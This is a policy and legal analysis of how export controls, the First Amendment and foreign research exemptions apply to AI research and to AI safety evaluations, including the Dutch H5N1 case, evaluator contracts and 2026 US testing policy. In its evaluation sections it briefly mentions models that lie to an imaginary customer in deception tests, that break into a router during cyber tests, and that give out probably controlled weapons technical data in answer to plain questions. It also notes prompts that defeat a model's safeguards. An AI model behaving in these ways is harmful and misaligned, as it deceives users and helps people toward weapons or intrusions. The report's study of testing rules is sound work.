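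Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Enforcing a classification scheme against private researchers could therefore lead to prior restraints. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and they doubt that it could do so with predictions about future AI. They also find that no existing law gives an agency the necessary power. Congress would have to pass a new law, which it could model on the Atomic Energy Act.

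The premise about research is sound, and companies may have more protection than Mark and Scher suggest. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which mainly means advertising and other offers to do business. A paper that proves a theorem is not an advertisement just because its author works for a company. It should not matter much that an AI model found the proof, since a person decides to publish it and other people read it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model.

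Classification amounts to a prior restraint if the government enforces it with a court order against publication, but ordinarily not if it relies on a law that punishes researchers after they publish. Such a law might still silence a scientist who fears prison. A court would examine it closely under the First Amendment, but without the heaviest presumption against the government.

Security clearances could also change the legal position, because the government can enforce the agreements researchers sign to get a clearance, as it did against the former CIA officer. The dispute would then be about whether the government can require people to sign such agreements before they do privately funded mathematics.

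The legal standard is also less settled than it looks. The phrase "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" comes from a separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case that Justice Potter Stewart wrote and one other justice joined. Mark and Scher attribute it to the Supreme Court's unsigned opinion, which says only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Some of the justices also stressed that Congress had not authorised the injunction. A statute on AI research would remove that objection, as the Atomic Energy Act did in *The Progressive*.

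The premise about evidence is now the most outdated. In September 2025, Mark and Scher could write that there had been no demonstration of destruction by AI. The withheld attacks have still not been shown to cause any, but the government could now show a judge a specific method and a list of systems that depend on the cryptography it weakens, which is much better evidence than a forecast about superintelligence.

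It might still not be enough. Matishak and Martin quote a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies that the discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The companies' lawyers would surely quote it too. The government could answer that the agencies were describing the threat while the methods were secret, and that publishing them would change it. It would then have to explain why an injunction would help if a foreign laboratory might find the same weakness within months.

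An injunction against publishing one working attack for a limited time therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving. A general power to classify AI research is much less likely to survive, because it would cover many papers whose publication would harm nobody. It would also be hard to enforce. Mark and Scher observe that building a nuclear weapon requires materials the public cannot get, while AI research needs far less specialised equipment. Most cryptographic attacks are even easier to share, since the whole method can fit in an email.

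Compulsory review before publication falls between these two, because it resembles a licensing scheme more than a ban. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts require of such schemes: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The NSA could design a review that met these requirements, with a short deadline for each paper and a judge to settle disputes, but Congress would have to authorise it first. An indefinite pause at the agency's request has none of these safeguards.

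## How other countries define open research

In the United States, unpublished results stay outside the EAR mainly because the researchers are free to publish them and intend to. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the exclusion depends on what the research is for, so a plan to publish does much less to keep a project with a practical aim outside export control. Australia's test is closer to the American one.

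### The European Union's exemption for basic research

EU Regulation 2021/821 covers exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, and member states issue the licences. The regulation exempts technology that results from "basic scientific research", technology and software already "in the public domain", and the minimum information needed for most patent applications.

The regulation defines basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts. The work must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The European Commission's non-binding guidance for research organisations, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), interprets this condition as excluding applied research.

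The Commission suggests judging a project partly by its technology readiness level, a rating from 1 to 9 of how close a technology is to use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and anything higher does not qualify. Industry funding also makes a project less likely to qualify, especially if the sponsor can comment on papers or ask for temporary exclusive use of the results.

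If an engineer in Munich studies how alloys crack under heat in order to make turbine blades last longer, her research is probably too applied for the EU exemption, even if she is free to publish it.

A European scientist also cannot rely on the public-domain exemption until her findings are public. The European Commission advises that intending to release controlled technology does not exempt it, and that releasing it without a licence could itself break the law. She may therefore need a licence to post a controlled method online, whereas an American who posted the same method would generally take it outside the EAR.

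Most papers don't need an exemption, because they contain no controlled technology. Most of the EU list controls only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the listed performance. For example, the Commission says that a paper describing maraging steel, a very strong alloy, is not controlled if it doesn't explain in detail how to make the steel, but a new process for producing steel of the listed strength is. The Commission also says that performance data and general descriptions of procedures are usually not specific enough to count as technology. If a few passages of a paper do contain controlled technology, only those passages need a licence.

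### The Dutch influenza case

The most important test of the EU exemptions began with Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. He wanted to know whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but almost all of them had caught it from birds.

Fouchier's team, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, genetically altered the virus and then passed it repeatedly from sick ferrets to healthy ones. Scientists use ferrets because their airways resemble human airways. The team found that as few as five mutations could make the virus airborne. Enemark (2017) notes in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* that none of the ferrets infected through the air died. Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted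 a paper to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted a similar study to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish them only after removing details that could help someone misuse the research. The board had no legal power to enforce its recommendation, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In February 2012 participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication, because the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised manuscripts, though six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

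By then the Dutch government had intervened. The American debate had taken it by surprise, and it saw an export licence as its only instrument, according to slides on the case published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. Highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses were on the EU control list. On 7 March the health minister told parliament that anyone sending the details outside the EU needed a permit, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Enemark describes this as the first time a European government had required a scientist to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

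Fouchier at first refused to apply, saying he did not want to set a precedent. The maximum penalty for sending the paper without a permit was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest on 24 April and received the permit three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the study was basic research into how flu viruses become transmissible and that the methods were in the public domain because other scientists had already described them. According to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, the government replied that the overall objective might well be fundamental, but the individual experiments had practical objectives, and known methods could still produce new results.

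On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court held that exemptions should be read narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons. It also found that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the research was not basic, and that individual scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified.

The court found that Fouchier's team had used known methods but made choices that led to new results. It treated *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as further evidence that the findings were new and therefore not yet in the public domain. The court accepted that licensing could delay scientific papers, but gave more weight to monitoring research that might help someone make weapons.

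The ruling on practical aims is open to criticism because almost every experiment has an immediate practical goal, such as growing a crystal or producing a mutation. If that were enough to make research applied, very little laboratory work would be basic. The regulation's test is what the work is "primarily" directed towards, which suggests looking at the project as a whole. Charatsis points out that the OECD's manual on research statistics, which contains a similar definition, includes "oriented" basic research, where scientists seek general knowledge they expect to be useful later. Fouchier's study could fit that description.

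But Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the study's value for vaccines and surveillance. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, called his position "not so coherent" in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The court was also right that an exemption would achieve little if researchers made the final decision on whether they qualified for it.

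The reasoning about publication is harder to fault on the wording of the exemption, which covers only what is already available. But this means the public-domain exemption cannot protect a new finding before its release. A journal's interest in a paper counted against Fouchier, whereas it would help an American researcher show that her work was the kind scientists ordinarily publish.

In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. Enemark dates the decision to 18 June, and the Dutch judiciary published it on 15 July. Fouchier had received a permit without conditions and had suffered no damage apart from legal costs, so the court held that he had no remaining legal interest in the dispute and that the district court should never have heard the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could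 demand a permit.

The 2013 ruling is therefore not a precedent, but researchers did not win a right to publish without a licence. Van der Bruggen said in 2015 that the common view was still that scientists had to apply for one, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats material that is not yet public the same way the Haarlem court did.

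The case also exposed practical problems. The Dutch authorities treated Fouchier as the exporter because an author can withdraw a paper before publication. But a journal may forward the manuscript to reviewers in several countries, and Charatsis finds it unclear who is responsible for those transfers. Van der Bruggen thought publishing in a Dutch journal should formally need no licence, although readers abroad might see the paper online within minutes. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens.

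Enemark objects that the government could only refuse permission or allow full publication. He proposes a permit to send the complete findings to named scientists who need them. This would preserve details that a redacted paper would lose, but somebody would have to choose the recipients, and any of them could leak the findings.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

British law has much the same exemptions as EU law. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* is stricter in one respect, because it limits basic research to work done "solely" to obtain new knowledge. The EU definition uses "principally", as does a definition quoted by the law firm Fieldfisher. The government suggests that research at technology readiness levels 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify, as is a project whose only planned output is a peer-reviewed article. The exemption does not cover military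 technology, or cases where the government has concerns about the recipient, use or destination.

Some British institutions also consider contract terms. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* advises staff that research can count as basic only if it has no links to industry and no partner imposes conditions on publication. This comes close to applying the American test as well as the European one.

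British researchers need a licence to send controlled, non-exempt research abroad for peer review, because it is not yet in the public domain. Once the research is published, they no longer need one. According to Fieldfisher, publishing is not itself controlled unless something else restricts it, such as a contract or a security classification. A chemist in Leeds could therefore need a licence to email a draft to a reviewer in Boston but not to post the same draft on a public website. It is odd that the rule makes peer review harder than immediate release, since it is meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading.

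The UK has no deemed export rule. If the chemist explains her method to a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory and nothing leaves the country, she has not exported it. However, some foreign students need separate government clearance before they can study sensitive subjects.

Australia moved towards the American approach with its *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024*, which took effect that September. The act defines fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results are intended for public disclosure or would ordinarily be published or shared broadly. The results must also be free of any restriction on disclosure for purposes connected with the security or defence of Australia or any foreign country. An Australian team that lets a US agency block its papers on security grounds would therefore lose the exception.

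Australia's definition does not mention proprietary restrictions. A sponsor's right to veto publication for commercial reasons might therefore not end the exception if scientists would ordinarily publish that kind of research, whereas under the EAR it would end the exclusion for the results it covers. However, the Australian exception covers only technology, not software, which makes it narrower than the EAR exclusion in that respect.

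Researchers needed the exception because the same act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply controlled technology to many foreign persons inside Australia without a permit. Supplying it to British and American citizens, among others, is generally not an offence. Universities had lobbied for months over the bill, and some scientists feared it would stop them talking freely at conferences, as the news service Science|Business reported in *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration*. Parliament put the definition in the act itself, so ministers cannot change it by regulation. This matters because scientists starting a multi-year project need to know that the exception will not disappear "at the stroke of a pen", according to evidence quoted in *Key issues*, a Senate committee report published by the Parliament of Australia.

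### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry presented the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

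The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

A foreign laboratory could therefore keep testing a Chinese model through its API. Chinese researchers could discuss published training methods with colleagues abroad, but the exemption would not clearly cover restricted methods they had not yet published. In that respect, the exemption resembles the EU's public-domain rule more than the American exclusion. The ministries have not finalized the list, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that some transfers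 had required advance registration since the day the draft appeared.

### A British institute tests an American model

Suppose an independent institute in London tests a US company's unreleased model to see whether it can help someone grow a listed pathogen. The company supplies confidential notes on how the model works, and the institute wants to publish a report. Each transfer of information may fall under British rules, American rules or both.

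| Step | UK export rules | US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company sends its notes to London | Nothing leaves the UK | The EAR apply to any technology in the notes, and a licence may be necessary |
| A tester shows the notes to an Indian colleague in London | Not an export | Counts as sending any technology subject to the EAR to India |
| The institute emails its results to the company | A licence is necessary if they contain controlled technology and no exemption applies | Usually none, because the results are going to the United States |
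| The institute sends a draft to a reviewer in Canada | The same test as for the company | The EAR apply if the draft contains US technology from the notes, or enough controlled US technology mixed with the institute's own |
| The institute posts the report online | Usually none, unless a contract or classification restricts it | Generally none |

The institute could not safely rely on the British exemption for basic research, because testing one product for one danger has a specific practical aim. The exemption would matter only if the results contained controlled technology. A score of how many questions the model answered correctly almost certainly would not contain any, but a transcript with working instructions for producing the pathogen might.

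Even with a British licence to send the draft to Canada, the institute would need the company's consent if their contract gave the company a veto.

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, said it would publish only some of its results and would hold back proprietary information, security-sensitive information and details of its methods. Late that year it published joint reports with its American counterpart on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 instead combined results from tests of more than 30 models, mostly without naming them. The institute also publishes Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, so outsiders can use the same tools even when it withholds a model's results.

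## Which parts of an AI safety evaluation qualify as open research

An AI safety evaluation usually produces six kinds of material: questions or tasks for the model, the model's answers, testing methods, data on how people perform at similar tasks, summary scores, and written conclusions. The EAR have no special rule for any of them. For each, a tester has to ask whether it contains technology for something on the control list, whether she intends to publish it, and whether anyone has accepted a restriction on it.

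Most cases can be settled by asking whether the item contains listed technology. If it doesn't, export law usually lets the tester send it to foreign colleagues, even if a contract forbids her to publish it. Listed technology stays outside the EAR only as fundamental research or published information, so it matters whether she intends to publish it and whether she has agreed not to.

The exclusion also requires research of a kind whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Academics and non-profit testers regularly publish question sets, scores and reports, so an evaluation written for publication has a good claim to the exclusion, though a developer's private checks on its own product have a weaker one. Testers commonly withhold answers that could help somebody build a weapon, so a laboratory claiming the exclusion for such answers might struggle to show that its field ordinarily publishes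 them, even if it sincerely planned to do so itself.

### From question sets to written conclusions

A multiple-choice question can reveal a fact because the correct answer is printed among the options. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a public question set that tests models for hazardous knowledge, describes its team's screening process. The team immediately dropped any question that experts thought was sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, outside lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

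The published questions are now outside the EAR, but any dropped questions that contain technology are still subject to it because the team decided to withhold them. Testers also keep some questions secret only to stop developers from training models on the answers. This is also withholding, but it has little effect on questions about honesty or arithmetic, which contain no listed technology.

Testing methods include the software that runs the tests and the prompts that get the best performance out of a model. They rarely contain instructions for making a listed item. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that existing controls on AI software covered only niche systems whose developers do not release the weights. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is therefore unlikely to contain listed technology, although the developer may badly want to keep it secret.

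Data on human performance measure how often novices or experts complete a task, with or without a model's help. Readers can't learn how to do the task from a success rate, but they might from the participants' notebooks and screen recordings, so a team has to read those before releasing them.

Summary scores are the easiest part of an evaluation to clear. Reporting that a model answered 70 per cent of the virology questions correctly does not help a reader grow a virus. Written conclusions are usually just as safe, unless they include a dangerous passage to illustrate a finding.

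The model's answers are the hardest to sort, because a single test may produce thousands of them and nobody chose their contents in advance.

### Why the subject matters

In a test for deception, the model might lie to an imaginary customer. The transcript describes no item on either control list, and neither do the results of tests of honesty, general ability or willingness to obey instructions. Even if the testers publish nothing, any technology in the results would normally be EAR99.

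*Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* identifies the Commerce Control List entries relevant to biology. Entries 1C351 and 1C353 cover pathogens, toxins and certain genetic material, and 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. 1E001 applies only to information peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list, so a transcript that explains how to sterilise a flask is not listed technology, but one that solves a specific problem in producing a listed virus may be. An answer about an agent modified for military use may be technical data under the ITAR.

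Controls on chemistry are divided in a similar way. The Munitions List includes chemical warfare agents, and the Commerce list includes many of the chemicals and some of the equipment for making them. An accurate answer about nuclear weapon design could be Restricted Data, which stays controlled even if researchers plan to publish it. Answers about reactors or uranium enrichment come under Energy Department rules, which have their own exception for fundamental research.

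Export controls restrict cyber evaluations less. Since March 2022, the Commerce list has covered technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning roughly programs that evade detection or defeat a computer's protections to take data or change how the computer runs. The entry does not apply to responding to a cyber incident or to vulnerability disclosure, which is reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. A separate licence exception permits many other transfers, with tighter limits for countries such as China and Russia.

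Suppose a model under test breaks into a German company's router. The tester can send the manufacturer a full explanation without a licence. If she sends the same explanation to a friend in São Paulo who is checking her scoring, that does not legally count as vulnerability disclosure, because the friend cannot fix the router. She would then need the licence exception, or the fundamental research exclusion if she intends to publish the explanation and is free to do so.

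### Foreign experts on evaluation teams

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, by the lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), is the fullest account of the problem in biology. They argue that American companies can break export law by testing their own models in good faith, even if nothing leaves the country.

Evaluators give a model long tasks, such as designing a pathogen sequence and drafting a matching laboratory protocol, and hold extended conversations with it about weapons. Experts must judge the answers, and many of the best ones are from Canada, Britain or the European Union. Sharing controlled results with them can count as an export even inside the United States, where it is called a deemed export.

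A licence can take a month or more, and one round of testing might need several authorisations from two departments. Competition, however, pushes companies to finish an evaluation within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say a company must therefore choose whether to delay its product, test only with Americans and accept a worse evaluation, or risk a violation.

They also doubt that openness avoids export control. Under both sets of regulations, information counts as published or in the public domain only if it meets specific criteria, including general availability to the public. A company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally don't meet them. This is clearly right for results that a company never intends to release, but results awaiting publication can still qualify for the EAR's fundamental research exclusion.

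The delay is also less of a problem under the EAR than their opening examples suggest. As they explain later, many biological technologies need no licence for members of the Australia Group, which include Canada, Britain and the EU states. Another exception can cover a foreign government agency working with the United States or an ally on biodefence. The EAR's delays therefore mainly affect specialists from other countries and work with a few toxins such as ricin.

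The problem is as serious as they say under the ITAR. The exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents, so a company has to withhold it from every foreign colleague or obtain an authorisation. Both departments can grant multiyear authorisations for named foreign recipients. If a company that tests models regularly knows whom it will employ, it could apply once and avoid a month's wait before each release.

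The EAR also forbid Americans on the team to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. Someone who gets a model to describe such a weapon might wonder whether she has helped to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That must be the better reading, since the rule would otherwise punish people for checking whether a danger exists, but BIS has not confirmed it in guidance.

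At least one developer saw export licensing as an obstacle. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about "regulatory roadblocks" to safety testing (Lehane, 2025). He asked that the Commerce and State Departments either issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive subjects, or confirm that companies needed no such authorisation.

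The alternative suggests that even OpenAI was unsure whether the law required a licence. Lehane wanted to let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy approval process. But neither his letter nor the lawyers' article mentions an evaluation that a licence delayed, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. Some companies may simply have kept foreign staff away from the riskiest material, and there would be no public record of that.

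### Can a model's answer be controlled technology?

All of this assumes that export controls can apply to text from a model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that they clearly can. The EAR define technology, and the ITAR define technical data, by what the information enables someone to do, regardless of who or what wrote it. A missile schematic, for example, is equally useful to a foreign army whether it comes from a chatbot or a stolen file.

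The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute tested publicly available models from four leading American developers with questions covering several categories of the Munitions List. An expert who formerly helped the State Department decide which items belong on that list took part in the assessment. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

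The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have extracted more. However, they did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and they describe the exercise as a proof of concept. The institute also judged for itself, without an official ruling, that the answers were probably controlled.

The institute has not said which categories it tested, so that others cannot use the list as a guide. That is sensible, but the institute still has answers that it believes the ITAR may control and does not intend to publish.

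Such answers may not be controlled, partly because models learn largely from public text, and an answer that repeats a textbook is published information under the EAR. Just Security accepts that many answers are of this kind, but notes that a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources. It adds that making a model public does not make its answers published, since each answer goes to one user. This argument is persuasive for new combinations but much less so for facts that anyone could look up, and a tester may need hours of expert work to tell the two apart.

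A model's wrong instructions are probably not technology, because they are not necessary for making or using anything. But if an expert notes which step is wrong and how to correct it, her note may be more sensitive than the model's answer.

In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider it possible that the First Amendment protects model outputs. Any such protection would help a tester who wants to publish a transcript more than one who wants to show it privately to a foreign colleague, because requiring a licence for the private showing does not stop the tester from speaking to the public.

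Just Security's argument fits the wording of the regulations better. It is still uncertain whether a particular model answer is controlled, because the article found no authoritative guidance from either department on model outputs.

Evaluators, unlike ordinary users, can argue that a model's answers fall under the EAR exclusion for technology that "arises during" fundamental research, because the answers arise during the test. If the team is free to publish the answers and intends to, they can be outside the EAR as soon as the model produces them. But the exclusion helps least with the most dangerous answers, which are the most likely to need a licence, because responsible testers withhold them.

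If a Brazilian expert in San Francisco types the question herself, any release of technology happens when the answer appears on her screen, so a licence would have to be in place before anyone knew what the model would write. According to Just Security, the company that deploys a model and gives people access is the most defensible choice of exporter, and that company could face civil liability even if a user tricked the model.

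For tests inside a company, the article recommends a technology control plan of the kind universities and defence firms use for controlled work. It would include logs of what people ask the model, staff screening and training, and regular audits. Such a plan cannot replace a licence, but it can keep controlled answers away from people who do not have one. A later article, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), favours vetting staff according to risk over excluding foreigners altogether.

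### What evaluators give up by signing

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the leading companies largely decide who tests their models, what the tests cover and what becomes public.

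In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared losing trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), reported that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators.

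A developer's right to refuse publication has the same effect on the exclusion as a research sponsor's veto.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has disclosed more favourable terms. For a pilot exercise in early 2026, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control. They saw a draft a week before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stresses that this was notice, not a request for approval. METR made only minor changes in response to comments, for accuracy or to add information.

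A courtesy draft of this kind leaves the exclusion intact. It is less clear whether a right to approve evidence does. Section 734.8 permits the kind of check in which a sponsor removes its own internal documents. But if "non-public evidence" also includes what METR found by testing the model, the company can hold back METR's results, and the exclusion no longer covers them. The permission for such checks also might not apply to a company that provides access but no money, since it may not be a "sponsor".

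METR and Anthropic made a closer arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team would get access similar to employees' and would publish its risk assessments. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

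Narrow redaction categories help an evaluation qualify for the exclusion because the evaluator can publish everything else. But the terms for METR's first report under closer access appear to have been broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

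The loss is probably small for export control. The assessment examined how much AI speeds up research at one company. Its redacted passages may contain valuable trade secrets, but they are unlikely to explain how to make a listed item. METR's foreign staff could probably read most of them without a licence, if the contract allowed it. The same right to redact could matter a great deal if it applied to the results of a biology evaluation.

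Evaluators can also lose the exclusion without a formal veto. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with excessive control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. A contractual right to publish is of little use if evaluators need the company's consent to take anything off its premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that assessors may avoid awkward disclosures because they need access to the next model. Such pressure alone does not mean that an evaluator has accepted a restriction, but if the evaluator gives in and withholds a result, any technology in that result loses the exclusion.

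Internal secrecy is less of a problem, because a laboratory can keep its data confidential before publication and still intend to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that the organisation limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it under code names. This practice reduces the number of people who might accidentally receive controlled technology, although it does not by itself screen them by nationality.

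The ITAR's fundamental research entry applies only to universities, so a non-profit evaluator cannot use it, whatever agreements it signs. A university partner could use the entry for its own research on campus if it accepted no restrictions, but not for the non-profit's work.

### A biology evaluation, item by item

Suppose a non-profit laboratory in Boston has three weeks to test whether an unreleased model could help a novice produce a listed virus. The team has four Americans, plus a Briton and a Brazilian who are not permanent residents of the United States. A few tasks concern ricin, and a few concern altering an agent for military use. The team plans to publish a report but will withhold anything that could help somebody make a weapon. The developer may remove its own confidential information from the report but has no other control.

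The table gives the most likely result for each item.

| Material | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and written conclusions | Publishable | They say how well the model performed, not how to do the task |
| Software that runs the test | Publishable | It contains no technology for a pathogen, once the team has taken the questions out |
| Success rates of novices and experts | Publishable | They are statistics, though privacy rules may still apply |
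| Question set | Publishable after removal of detail | Some questions or answer keys may give away a sensitive step |
| Participants' notebooks | Publishable after removal of detail | They may record a procedure |
| Ordinary transcripts | Publishable after removal of detail | Most repeat public biology, but a few lines may go further |
| Accurate, unpublished detail on producing the virus | Licence needed for the Brazilian | Britain is in the Australia Group and Brazil is not |
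| Accurate, unpublished detail on producing ricin | Licence needed for both foreigners | Ricin kept the stricter treatment |
| Detail on altering an agent for military use | State Department authorisation probably needed for both | The ITAR exemption for Britain leaves out biological agents |

Removing detail makes the report safe to publish, but the laboratory still has the detail, and any technology in it is now subject to the EAR. The laboratory should therefore store the deleted passages separately and record who can open them. It should keep the experts' corrections to the model's answers in the same place.

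The team could in principle take most of the virus material outside the EAR by publishing it in full. This would avoid the need for a licence for one colleague but make the method available to everyone.

A licence could take longer than the evaluation, so the team has to assign tasks before the evaluation starts. The Brazilian can write questions from published sources, run the general biology tests and analyse the scores. She should not question the model about producing the virus, because she might receive controlled technology before anyone could stop her. The Briton can work on the virus but not on ricin or the military tasks.

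If the Brazilian is the team's best virologist, this plan makes the evaluation worse. The laboratory could avoid that next time by applying early for a multiyear licence that names her. The application would have to describe the kinds of technology she might see, which is easier for a fixed set of tasks than for open-ended conversation with a model.

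## What happened to US evaluation results in 2026

Until June 2026, the US government published some of what it learned by testing AI models. That month, officials told its main civilian testing office to stop publishing, and the office had not resumed by November. Also in June, the government ordered a classified testing programme and used export control for the first time to restrict access to an AI model. It relied on a different power for each of these three actions, and each power binds different people.

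### CAISI's public reports and private tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, valued these reports because they publicly compared Chinese models with American ones. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026) added that CAISI's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

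CAISI could test DeepSeek's open models without an agreement because anyone can download them, but it needed developers' cooperation to test unreleased American models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

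The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, made no provision for public transparency about testing. CAISI could publish results on American models, as it had in its joint reports with the British institute in 2024, but no agreement is known to have required it to. Some of its work was therefore probably confidential before the White House intervened.

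### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes that determination. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

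Classifying this work is legally straightforward because the government designs the benchmark and runs the tests. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not call for secrecy about tests for deception or for help with biological weapons. It also does not call for classifying tests a company runs for itself. A researcher who receives a classified assessment may use it to improve her work but cannot publish it.

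The order also calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements, including ones on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Because these are conditions on the government's access, they probably protect mainly the developer. They could keep a test result from the public even if none of it is classified.

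Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section to justify a licensing scheme, but the order elsewhere preserves their existing statutory powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to demand licences for two models. The clause also does not protect anyone who wants to publish test results, because it covers only the models themselves.

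### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

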